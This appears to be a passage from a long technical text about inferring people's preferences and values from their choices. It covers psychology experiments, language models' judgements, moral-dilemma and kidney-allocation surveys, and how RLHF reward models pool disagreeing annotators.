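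The overall chance of a choice also isn't enough by itself to show how much the choice reveals about whether the person likes X. The first and third choices both have an overall chance of 0.50, but the first provides no evidence about X because both bags contain it.

### Ranking 47 choices

In the first experiment, 85 students at Carnegie Mellon University each sorted 47 cards. Each card showed one to five options made up of at most five different items, and marked one option as chosen. The chosen option always included an item called X. For 43 students the items were candies, and they ordered the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked candy X. The other 42 saw electric shocks to different parts of the body and judged how well the person tolerated shock X. The analysis left out five students whose rankings were far from the others'.

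Jern and colleagues gave each candy an independent normal prior with mean 4 and standard deviation 2, and used the same prior for each shock except with mean −4. They did not fit these numbers to the students' answers, and other values gave similar results. The table shows rank correlations with the students' average ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

| What the model ranks choices by | Candies | Shocks |
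|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of X, logit | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Probability that X is the favourite, logit | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Likelihood alone, logit | −0.51 | −0.28 |
| How improbable the choice was, logit | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Expected utility of X, probit | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Expected utility of X, linear rule | 0.96 | 0.71 |

For candies, the strongest evidence in both the students' ranking and the logit's is somebody choosing a bag with only X over a bag with the other four candies. The first 13 choices in the students' order are the weakest evidence in both rankings. Five of these offered only one bag, and in the other eight every bag contained X. None of the 13 provides any information about X, so the logit ranks them equally. The students ranked the five single-bag choices below the other eight, perhaps because there was obviously no alternative.

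The high correlation with expected utility does not depend on those 13 choices, which almost any sensible account would put at the bottom. In the published averages for the other 34 choices, it is still 0.98. The correlation with improbability alone is about 0.83 for these 34 choices, compared with 0.74 for the full set. An observer who only noticed surprising choices would therefore do fairly well when X is in some bags and not in others, and would go wrong mainly when it is in all of them. Duckie's choices between toys could not separate this kind of surprise from inferred utility, but the results from the 47 cards do, and they support utility.

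The students' rankings do not favour the logit in particular. The probit does about as well. For candies, a linear rule also does about as well, with the chance of choosing an option proportional to its utility instead of the exponential of its utility. This rule makes no sense for negative utilities, so Jern and colleagues had to modify it for shocks, where it does clearly worse. The experiment supports the idea that people reason back from some model of noisy choice, but the rankings provide little evidence about the shape of the noise.

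The journal *Cognition* later printed a one-page correction, *Corrigendum to "People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making"* (2018). The numbers given here come from the 2017 manuscript, so anyone who needs an exact figure should check it against the correction.

### Can a list of features do as well?

To test the rules of thumb fairly, Jern and colleagues listed ten features of a choice, such as the number of items in the chosen option, the number of options rejected and whether X was in every option. They then used linear regression to find the weights that best reproduced the students' average ranking. The regression fit the candy rankings less well than the logit did, even with all ten features, but it fit the shock rankings better than the logit with only two.

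A regression with ten weights and 47 data points can fit well by chance, so they also tested it on choices left out of the fitting. They split the 47 choices at random into 37 for fitting the weights, five for selecting the features and five for the test, and repeated this 500 times. The average correlation on the test choices was 0.77 for candies and 0.69 for shocks. The logit, which has no weights to fit, had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 on the same choices.

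The gap was smaller when the researchers used lasso regression, which penalises large weights and so overfits less. According to a footnote in the paper, the features then scored 0.85 for candies and 0.88 for shocks. This makes the logit's lead for shocks negligible, especially since the lasso's score varied a good deal from one set of five test choices to another. I think inverse decision-making clearly did better for candies, but the two methods did about equally well for shocks.

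The two accounts may be compatible. In an earlier paper on what appear to be the same students, *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning* (2011), the same three researchers suggested that inverse decision-making might describe the problem people solve, while features describe the mental shortcuts they use to solve it. That would also fit the children's results.

### Why the shocks divided people

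A choice reveals something different when the utilities are negative instead of positive. If somebody takes candy X over a bag of four other candies, they must like X a lot. But nearly anyone would take shock X over a set of four other shocks, and the logit's estimate for X stays at −4.00 after that choice. The students ranked this choice 23.5 out of 47 on average, about the middle.

They disagreed even more about a person who accepts four shocks, including X, to avoid a single different one. This choice would be very strange unless all four were quite tolerable, so the expected utility of X rises from −4.00 to −2.27, more than for any other choice. But the choice doesn't show whether X is more tolerable than the other three accepted shocks, so the probability that X is the most tolerable of the five rises only from 0.20 to 0.25. The students judged how strongly the choice suggests a tolerance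 for X, which could mean either how tolerable X is or whether it is the most tolerable shock.

Grouping the students by the similarity of their rankings showed that both readings were common. Of the 39 students in the analysis, ten formed a group whose average ranking followed expected utility, with a correlation of 0.97. Another thirteen formed a group whose average ranking followed the probability of being the most tolerable, with a correlation of 0.96. Neither version described a third group of six well, and the remaining ten did not fit into any sizeable group. The averages of 0.90 and 0.93 in the table therefore combine students who were answering different questions with others whose rankings the logit hardly describes.

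The regression on features gives similar results. For 21 of the 39 students, a single feature predicted the ranking better than the logit did, although the best feature differed from student to student. For most of the 41 students who ranked candies, the regression needed at least four features to match the logit, and for 13 of them even all ten were not enough. Adults seem to find it harder to reason about what people will tolerate than about what people want, or at least they reason about it in more varied ways.

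### Newtson's unexplained result

In Newtson's 1974 experiment, people read about two students who had both agreed to babysit for a professor when they could have gone to the beach or worked in the library. The reasons for each option varied, and readers judged which student was more eager to win the professor's favor. When only one of Newtson's two rules applied, or both pointed the same way, readers answered as expected. In one comparison the rules conflicted, and he could not say which should take precedence.

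Jern and colleagues repeated Newtson's experiment with candy and 160 people recruited online. In the conflicting case, Lee takes a bag with X and A, and leaves a bag with B and C and another with D and E. Rachel takes a bag with only X, and leaves a bag with C and another with E. Lee gave up more candies to get X, which suggests that he likes it more, but Rachel chose a bag with nothing else in it, which suggests that she does. The new participants judged that Rachel likes X more, as Newtson's readers had judged of the person in her position.

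The small example above shows why. If every candy has a utility of 1 or 2 with the same prior as before, Rachel's choice and Lee's each have an overall chance of 1/3, so they are equally surprising. If X is worth 2 to Rachel, she takes her bag 46.3% of the time. If X is worth 2 to Lee, he takes his 45.4% of the time. Lee's figure is lower because he may not care for A, and the other bags may each hold two candies he likes. Given their choices, the expected utility of X is 1.556 for Rachel and 1.545 for Lee. The difference is tiny, but it follows from the logit without any extra rule about which consideration matters more.

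The logit predicted the direction of the average answer in all eight comparisons. The researchers could not test whether it also predicted the size of the differences, because with 20 people per comparison, no two comparisons differed reliably from each other. The smallest of the eight effects is also uncertain. Jern and Kemp's *Decision factors that support preference learning* (2011) appears to describe the same 160 people, and it reports that this effect was only marginally significant (p = 0.059) under a different statistical test.

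### Do observers expect perfect choosers?

An observer who assumed that people always choose the option with the highest utility would give nearly the same answers in both experiments. Jern and colleagues therefore designed a third, in which 30 people compared eight pairs of choices that such an observer would consider equally informative. In one kind of pair, one person chooses X once and another makes the same choice several times. The repetitions add no information if people always follow their preferences, but if their choices are noisy, each repetition makes it less likely that the first choice was a fluke.

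In all eight comparisons, participants on average saw stronger evidence where the logit predicted it. They apparently did not expect people to choose perfectly. But a rule such as "more choices and more rejected options mean a stronger preference" would give many of the same answers, and this experiment, unlike the first, did not test the logit against a list of features.

The third experiment also included menus on which the same rejected bag appeared more than once. An observer who assumes a logit model treats a choice of X over two identical bags of A as stronger evidence of liking X than a choice of X over one. This is the observer's version of the red bus/blue bus problem. Jern and colleagues acknowledge that their model would wrongly infer a stronger liking for driving if the commuter had turned down two identical buses instead of one. People may make the same mistake, or they may think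 the choice is partly random, as the children seem to have thought of Squirrel's. They probably wouldn't expect randomness in a choice between $10 and $20.

### Language models given the same 47 choices

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, often have to work out what a user wants from what the user has done. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, gave the 47 choices to five models in April and May 2024. GPT-4 Turbo could not produce a valid ranking of all 47 at once, so each model compared the choices in pairs, which takes 1,081 comparisons for a full set. The researchers ranked the choices by how many comparisons each won. They repeated this about as many times as there had been students, except with Claude 3 Opus, which they ran five times to save money.

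The table shows the rank correlation between each model's ranking and the students'. The models either answered immediately or wrote out their reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting).

| Model | Candies, immediate answer | Candies, reasoning first | Shocks, immediate answer | Shocks, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
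| Claude 3 Opus | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.87 |

With reasoning, GPT-4o ranked the candy choices almost exactly as the students had. Without reasoning, its ranking was closer to one based on improbability alone (0.77) than to the students' (0.65), so it seems to have relied largely on how surprising each choice was. For shocks, its ranking after reasoning agreed better with the students' (0.87) than with either version of the logit (0.68 and 0.74). Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may share some of the shortcuts people use.

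The published ranking may have been in the models' training data. Liu and colleagues argue that it could not have helped, because they used pairwise comparisons, reworded the instructions and shuffled the colours and the order of everything. These changes make rote recall unlikely. A model could still have learned the general principles from papers on the subject, but it would then have had to apply them correctly to the cards.

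### How rational do the models take people to be?

Liu and colleagues conclude from the rankings that the models, like people, assume that others choose rationally. They say the students ascribe "almost perfectly rational" decision-making to others. The 47 choices cannot support that description, because an observer who expects noisy choosers and one who expects perfect maximisers rank them in nearly the same order. Only the eight comparisons in the third experiment can distinguish these observers, and in those comparisons people did not expect perfection. Giving the same eight comparisons to language models would be a simple way to find out what the models expect.

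A second task in the same paper gives better evidence for the title's claim. Here the models worked in the other direction, predicting which of two gambles a person would take, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. The researchers compared these predictions with real choices on 9,831 such problems. When GPT-4o reasoned first, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average. The real choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule, and GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.61 with the real choices.

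Part of the gap between 0.94 and 0.48 comes from the form of the answers. GPT-4o named one gamble per problem, which can match an all-or-nothing rule exactly, whereas the human data are the shares of people who took each gamble. If 60% of people take the first gamble, it is the best guess for each person, so a forecaster can name it every time without believing that everyone would take it. But when Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the share of people instead, the correlations with the rule fell only slightly. When they asked it what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to what the humans had actually chosen.

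People may have the same bias. Faro and Rottenstreich found in 2006 that people predicting how others will gamble underestimate how much risk sways those choices. Liu and colleagues had no human predictions for their 9,831 problems, so their results don't show whether a person would have done better than GPT-4o.

All five models date from 2024, and later work suggests that newer models may behave differently. That work covers the models' own choices, not what they infer about other people's. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that models' choices under risk generally follow expected utility, with some systematic distortion of the probabilities. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran a large set of psychology and economics experiments on several families of models and found that answers in preference tasks become more human-like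 as models become larger or more advanced. A model that gambles more like a person might also predict people better, but that needs a separate test.

### Agreeing with observers and being right

The people on the 47 cards are imaginary and have no real taste for candy X, so no ranking of the cards can be correct or incorrect about them. The correlations of 0.98 for the logit and 0.97 for GPT-4o measure how well each reproduces students' judgements, not how well anyone can tell what another person wants.

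An observer can rank choices just as other people do and still be wrong about what the chooser prefers. Suppose half of all people value X at 1 more than A, the other half value it at 1 less, and someone takes X over A. An observer who assumes people always choose what they prefer will be certain that this person prefers X. If people actually choose with logit noise of the standard size, the probability is only 73%, so this observer will be fully confident each time but wrong about more than a quarter of the people who take X. An observer who allows for the noise would also treat taking X as evidence of preferring it, so comparing the two observers' rankings might never reveal the difference.

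Observers' prior expectations about what people like can also mislead them. Jern and colleagues avoided this problem by giving participants no reason to expect one candy to be more popular than another. In real life, observers often start from their own tastes. Orhun and Urminsky found in 2013 that people's attitudes to political candidates influenced how they thought others felt about the same candidates, even when those others had voted differently from them. A language model that learned to imitate such judgements would reproduce this error.

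Real observers can also see how long a person takes to decide, which the cards left out. In *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024) point out that a choice shows which option somebody prefers but reveals little about how strongly, while a fast decision suggests a strong preference and a slow one suggests doubt. The 47 cards conveyed strength by varying what the person gave up. Outside the laboratory, the options seldom reveal as much, so an observer who sees the person hesitate has more evidence than one who sees only the choice.

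To measure the accuracy of tastes inferred from choices, researchers need to know the choosers' tastes from another source. For example, people could rate candies privately and then choose between bags of them while others watch. Researchers could then compare the observers' estimates and a language model's with the ratings and with each other.

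## Moral dilemmas and kidney allocation: fitting values to people's verdicts

Some decisions that people may hand to software, such as which of two patients should get a kidney, have no agreed right answer. Several research teams have proposed asking people for verdicts on example cases, fitting a choice model to the answers and letting the software act on the fitted utilities. A taste coefficient then represents a moral weight, such as the value a person places on saving one more child. The verdicts are usually the only evidence of these weights, so the method works only if the verdicts reflect reasonably stable values.

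### Thirteen dilemmas per visitor

The largest collection of such verdicts comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Each session has 13 dilemmas. In one dilemma, the car can hit three elderly pedestrians who are crossing against the light, or swerve and kill the two adults and a child riding in it. The site uses 20 kinds of character, including a pregnant woman, a male athlete, a female doctor and a dog.

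Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, fitted what amounts to a mixed logit to these verdicts. They translated the characters into 18 abstract features, so that saving a female doctor counts towards both "female" and "doctor". The utility of an outcome is the weighted sum of the features of everyone it saves, and a logit gives the probability that a person makes the car swerve. Each person's weights come from a normal distribution for a group, such as the people of one country, and the researchers estimated the weights by hierarchical Bayes. The distribution includes covariances, so if people who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, a person's answer about an infant is evidence about both weights.

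To test the hierarchical model, Kim and colleagues drew samples of 4 to 128 people from a set of 10,000 visitors. They fitted the model to each person's first eight verdicts and predicted the other five. They also tried three simpler models. Two gave everybody the same weights, either on the characters or on the abstract features, and the third gave each person separate weights with no group distribution. The hierarchical model predicted best, and its accuracy rose as the sample grew. The paper plots the accuracies without stating the percentages. The model with separate weights did not improve with more people, because it doesn't use one person's answers to estimate another's weights, and eight verdicts are too few to determine 18 weights.

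Among 1,727 American visitors, people took longer to answer dilemmas where the model put the probability of swerving close to 50%, which fits the idea that a slow decision suggests doubt.

### One decision for 1.3 million voters

A car can only do one thing, so its designers need a way to combine people's weights. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system from 18,254,285 verdicts by 1,303,778 visitors to the site. The paper appeared at a conference in 2018. It describes each outcome by 23 features: the number of characters of each kind, the total number, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. The system works in three steps:

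1. Fit a separate probit model to each voter by maximum likelihood.
2. Average the weights over all the voters.
3. In an emergency, choose the option with the highest utility under the average weights.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that every voting rule that meets some mild conditions would accept this choice. But the voters in the proof are imaginary, drawn from the averaged model, not the people who visited the site. To find out how much the averaging loses, the researchers compared the system's choices with the winners of elections based on each voter's own fitted model. These elections used the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher a voter ranks it. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the two methods picked the same winner 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten.

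These figures measure how well the two methods agree, not how well the system predicts people's choices. Both methods start from the same fitted models, so they can agree and both be wrong. There is good reason to doubt the individual models, because each voter gave only about 14 verdicts. When there are fewer verdicts than weights, some set of weights will usually fit all of a person's answers perfectly, and the estimates then grow without limit, as they did when all 100 people chose the same option.

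In the team's own simulations with 20 features, the fitted models led to the right collective choice among five options 74.6% of the time with 30 verdicts per voter and 88.2% of the time with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest Kim's group distribution as a remedy for having too few verdicts. Asking more questions also helps. In a related project on distributing donated food, many participants answered up to 100 comparisons, and their models predicted comparisons with roughly 90% accuracy.

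### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out what happens when a population consists of two groups and everyone within a group has the same weights. They treat each group's weights as an arrow of length 1 and assume that dilemmas are equally likely to point in every direction. If the angle between the arrows is θ degrees, the groups disagree about a share θ/180 of all dilemmas. The average arrow lies between the two, and its angle to each shows how often that group gets its way. For a minority of 30%, their formulas give the following results:

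| Angle between the groups' weights | Dilemmas they disagree about | Disagreements the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The 30% minority always wins less than 30% of disputes, and it wins least often when it disagrees most with the majority. If people can report any weights they like, the majority can also exaggerate its weights enough to cancel out the minority's. Feffer and colleagues show that whenever neither group would gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute.

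A majority vote on each dilemma would be harsher than averaging, because it would give this minority nothing. For the Moral Machine voters, though, the two rules barely differ. A Borda count between two options is a majority vote, so the 98.2% agreement means that the side with fewer votes among the fitted models almost always lost under averaging too.

Picking one person at random for each decision and following that person's weights would settle exactly 30% of the disputes in the minority's favor, and nobody would gain from misreporting their values. But someone with extreme views would occasionally decide who lives, which would be hard to justify to the people who die as a result.

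Feffer's result also depends on giving every voter's weight vector the same length. In Noothigattu's system, a voter who answers more consistently gets larger weights and so has more influence on the average, whether or not that voter cares more.

### Choosing between kidney patients

In a kidney exchange, a patient whose willing donor is medically incompatible swaps donors with another patient in the same position. An algorithm searches for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. Several sets often tie, and *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used people's verdicts to break the ties.

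They first asked 100 people to each list four features that a policy for allocating kidneys should consider and four that it should ignore. Age was listed 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, though the instructions had mentioned it as an example. The corresponding counts were 53 and 5 for health-related behaviour, such as drinking, and 44 and 9 for general health. Another 289 people then each compared every pair of eight imaginary patients who differed in these three respects, making 8,092 comparisons in total.

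The table shows the Bradley-Terry scores fitted to these verdicts. A score is the exponential of a utility, and the most popular patient has a score of 1.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 1.000 | 0 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 | −1.44 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.103 | −2.27 |
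| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 0.070 | −2.66 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 | −3.33 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 | −3.73 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.011 | −4.48 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 | −5.89 |

Freedman and colleagues ran 20 simulations of five years of daily matching. Without priorities, about 62% of patients of each kind found a match. When the scores were used to break ties, the total number of patients matched stayed the same, but patients of the most popular kind found a match nearly twice as often as those of the least popular kind. Nearly all of the change was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs usually found a match either way.

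Noothigattu and colleagues object to using such scores as measures of social benefit. If 90% of people would choose a young patient over an old one, the young patient's score is nine times as high, but saving the young patient does not necessarily do nine times as much good. Freedman's team partly avoids the problem by never trading one transplant for two. They also replaced the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order, running from 1 down to 0.993, and almost the same patients found matches.

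The sizes of the scores could still matter in some ties. The original scores favour saving the first and last patients in the table over saving the second and third (1.003 against 0.340), while the replacement scores slightly favour saving the second and third (1.997 against 1.993). The simulations suggest that such conflicts have little effect overall.

A single set of scores also doesn't reflect the views of respondents who disagreed with the ranking. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, fitted a mixed logit to the same verdicts, with normally distributed weights on the three features. For each new pair in the simulated exchange, the computer drew a set of weights from this distribution to rank the possible recipients of the pair's donor kidney. On a scale from 1 (best) to 8, the median of the average ranks over 50 simulations was 3.24, compared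 with 3.66 with the single set of scores and 4.06 with no priorities.

This comparison favors the mixed logit because it scores each match by the same weights that the mixed logit version used to make its choices. The method gives unusual views some influence, much as picking a person at random would, but it also makes a patient's chances depend partly on whose values the computer happens to draw.

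### Asking the same question up to twenty times

Surveys like these normally ask each person a question only once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) invited people to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order each time. The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, where the repeated pairs appeared twice per session.

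The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers to a repeated case that matched their more common answer. It cannot fall below 50%, and someone who answered a case 20 times by tossing a coin would score 59% on average. Stability was about 99% on the easy cases. On the four cases that divided participants most, it ranged from 86% to 90%, so people departed from their usual choice 10% to 14% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%.) In the larger study's three divisive cases, the averages and spreads imply that a person's answers to the same case on two occasions would differ about one time in five. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer to any repeated case.

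Repeated answers also show whether the public is indifferent or divided, which one choice per commuter could not. In one case, patient A would gain 10 years of life, has an elderly dependent and has waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited three. A received 52.9% of the choices, but average stability was 86.4%, far above the 59% expected if people chose at random, so the public is divided. A logit with two equal groups, one valuing A at 1.85 above B and the other at 1.85 below, would produce nearly the same split and stability.

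Carelessness does not seem to explain the reversals. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, with a median of 8 seconds against 6 for the others. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices and found that people answered less consistently when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores (the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43). This test is a little circular because the repeated cases were part of the data used to fit the weights, so someone who keeps switching on a case will get weights that give its two patients similar scores.

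### Which reversals noise can explain

A defender of choice models can reply that the models require people's choice probabilities to stay the same, not their individual choices. Someone with a utility difference of 1.85 between two options will depart from their usual choice 14% of the time without changing their values. Reversals are useful because the choices of a person who never wavers don't show how far apart the utilities are. Boerstler and colleagues accept part of this argument. They agree that a person who is indifferent between two patients may choose differently each time while following a stable strategy, but they add that the patients themselves are not indifferent to who is chosen.

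The reply works for reversals that behave like independent noise. These should be common when the utilities are close and rare when they are far apart, which is roughly what the study found. They should also be spread evenly over the two weeks. If one participant chooses A ten times in the first week and B ten times in the second, and another makes the same twenty choices in a random order, both have a stability of 50%. But under independent noise, the chance that ten A's and ten B's fall into two separate blocks is about 1 in 92,000. The first participant has almost certainly changed their mind, which the stability score cannot show.

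Noise of this kind also cannot explain answers that shift together. If someone feels strict about obesity on Monday, all of Monday's verdicts will lean the same way. A survey that asks 60 questions in one sitting will then estimate Monday's weights precisely, but more questions that day won't show how the person's weights differ on other days. The second study's data allow a test, because each repeated case appeared twice per session. If people's weights change from day to day, two answers to the same case should agree more often within a session than across sessions, although memory could have the same effect. The published stability scores combine same-session and cross-session comparisons.

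Boerstler and colleagues argue that people change how they decide from one session to the next. They trained a separate random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on each session and checked how often the models' predictions matched on new cases. In the second study, predictions from two sessions by the same person matched 79.6% of the time, compared with 88.6% for simulated participants who applied a fixed list of rules without error.

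The gap does not show that anyone's values changed. A person with constant weights and ordinary logit noise would also fall short of someone who made no errors, because each session's model would be fitted to somewhat different random errors. A fairer baseline would simulate each participant's choices from their own fitted logit.

The researchers were also surprised that models of different people agreed 73.4% of the time, only about six points less than models of the same person. But they trained the models of different people on all the sessions and each model of the same person on only one. The extra data make the models of different people less erratic, so the comparison probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others.

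### Do people add up weights?

Every model so far assumes that each feature adds a fixed amount to a patient's utility. The kidney scores allow a rough check, because Freedman and colleagues scored the eight patients without this assumption. Heavy drinking lowers a patient's utility by 2.3 if the patient is young and has no other illness, by 1.9 if young with cancer, by 1.8 if old without cancer and by 2.2 if old with cancer. A single weight of about 2.0, which their additive version of the model gives, comes close to all four. (The published table lists the additive scores in a different order from its row labels.)

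Pooled verdicts can fit an additive pattern even when some people decide in other ways. If some respondents look only at age and others only at drinking, the pooled answers may look as though everyone weighs both. In an earlier attempt to go beyond simple weights, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*) applied machine learning to the Moral Machine data to improve a choice model while keeping it simple enough to interpret.

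More recent research studies individuals. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), interviewers asked people which features of a kidney patient should count. They then presented two patients who differed in only two of those features, each favouring a different patient, and asked for a verdict and the reasons for it. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) simulates deciders who follow rules that people have described in their own words, with 1,000 comparisons for each decider. Because the researchers know the true rule, they can check whether a fitted model recovers it. This check cannot show how many real people follow the rule, so the paper also fits its models to the verdicts of 15 and 40 real participants, one person at a time.

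Additive weights can reproduce some rules of thumb exactly. Someone who always picks the patient who has waited longer, and considers dependents only to break ties, makes the same choices as someone with a huge weight on waiting time and a small one on dependents. Additive weights can also represent a cut-off, such as ignoring any gain of less than five years, if the model includes an extra feature for it.

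Other rules do not fit any set of utilities. Suppose a person chooses the patient with more dependents when the expected gains are within five years of each other, and otherwise chooses the patient with the larger gain. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependents, B would gain 16 years and has one, and C would gain 12 years and has two. This person picks B over A, C over B and A over C every time. Any ranking of the three patients matches at most two of these verdicts, so their probabilities can add up to at most 2 in a random utility model, but this person's add up to 3. Even a mixed logit that drew new weights for every verdict could not reproduce them. Software that gives each patient a fixed score will rank at least one of the three pairs differently from this person, and its developer may attribute the mismatch to noise.

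## One reward model fitted to annotators who disagree

Chatbot developers also fit utilities to people's choices, but they usually fit a single set of utilities to everyone's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare answers that a language model has written, and the developer fits a reward model to their comparisons. The developer then trains the language model further to produce answers with high rewards. If the annotators value answers differently, the fitted reward is a compromise that follows from the logit formula rather than from anyone's decision, and it can favour an answer with a lower average utility than the alternative.

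### The standard method

A tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, still presents the single logit as the standard way to learn from comparisons. The method has three steps:

1. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. In the tutorial's example, a student asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. One answer suggests a polite explanation, and the other suggests saying "you were busy".
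2. The developer fits a Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, with a reward r for each prompt and answer in place of the utility.
3. The developer trains the language model to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty weight of γ, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/γ).

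The reward does not depend on who made the comparison, so the method treats all disagreement as noise. Two annotators who always choose opposite answers have the same effect on the fit as one annotator who tosses a coin.

### A narrow majority of choices

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show with two types of people how a single reward model can go wrong. Suppose 70% of annotators value an answer at 1 above some alternative, and the other 30% value it at 4 below. The mean relative utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. The first group chooses the answer 73.1% of the time and the second 1.8% of the time, so it is chosen 0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 1.8% = 51.7% of the time overall. The fitted reward is the logarithm of the odds, which is +0.07, so it is positive even though the mean utility is negative.

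A small error in the reward can have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose the original model writes the two answers equally often and the penalty weight is 0.1. Training on the fitted reward raises the share of the answer with the higher fitted reward to about two-thirds, while training on the mean utility would lower that answer's share to less than 1%.

The sign of the fitted reward is wrong only for some mixtures of the two groups:

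| Annotators who value the answer at +1 | Mean utility | Share of choices | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −1.0 | 44.6% | −0.22 |
| 70% | −0.5 | 51.7% | +0.07 |
| 80% | 0 | 58.8% | +0.36 |
| 90% | +0.5 | 66.0% | +0.66 |

The fitted reward becomes positive when the first group exceeds 67.6% of annotators, but the mean utility becomes positive only above 80%. The fitted reward doesn't follow the majority either, since in the first row 60% of annotators prefer the answer but its reward is negative. The second group has more influence there because its members almost never choose against their own preference.

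Their influence is limited, though, because a person who values the answer at −4 already rejects it 98% of the time, so a stronger dislike hardly changes the data. If the 30% valued the answer at −1,000, the mean utility would be about −299, and the fitted reward would still be +0.05.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This saves most users a little time but may deprive a few of information they need to afford college.

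### How much each annotator counts

For answers described by several features, Aouad and colleagues derive the weight that pooling gives each person. Let X be the difference between the two answers' features, and let β be a person's taste coefficients. Write Λ(t) for the logit curve 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), so the person chooses the first answer with probability Λ(β·X). The pooled estimate b is the single set of coefficients that maximises the likelihood, and it satisfies

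E[Λ(b·X) X] = E[Λ(β·X) X]

where E stands for an average over all pairs of answers and, on the right, over all people as well. The condition says that the fitted model and the real choices must have the same average relation to each feature.

Now suppose that X has a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Stein's lemma says that for such an X, the average of g(X)·X equals Σ times the average gradient of g. The gradient of Λ(β·X) with respect to X is Λ′(β·X)·β. Applying the lemma to both sides and cancelling Σ leaves

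E[Λ′(b·X)] · b = E[w(β) · β], where w(β) = E[Λ′(β·X)]

The factor in front of b is positive, so b points in the direction of a weighted average of people's tastes. The slope Λ′ equals p(1 − p), which is the variance of the choice of a person who picks the first answer with probability p. It is 0.25 for somebody who picks each answer half the time and 0.018 for somebody who picks the same answer 98.2% of the time. Pooling therefore gives the least weight to the people whose choices are most predictable.

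The table shows these weights for independent features with a standard deviation of 1. The size of a person's tastes is the length of β, the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients.

| Size of tastes | Weight | Pull on the estimate (weight × size) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.151 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.091 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.049 | 0.39 |

Pooling gives very decided people roughly equal influence on the estimate, however strong their tastes. The weight on a person's tastes shrinks to zero as those tastes get stronger, but the tastes grow at nearly the same rate, so the product levels off at about 0.4. Somebody with tastes of size 8 has about twice as much influence on the pooled estimate as somebody with tastes of size 1, compared with eight times as much in a true average. Aouad and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that pooling ignores extremely decided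 people altogether.

Uneven weights do no harm if annotators differ only in how consistently they choose, because their tastes all point in the same direction and so does any weighted average of them. The weights cause errors when annotators with stronger tastes want something different from the others. Suppose half of all annotators have tastes of 2 for detail and −1 for humour, and the other half have 0 for detail and 1 for humour. The average is 1 for detail and 0 for humour. The first half have stronger tastes and so get less weight (0.141 against 0.207), and the pooled estimate gives humour a positive coefficient, 23% as large as the one for detail. The fitted reward then disagrees with the mean utility on about 7% of pairs, even with unlimited data.

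### Pooling as a Borda count

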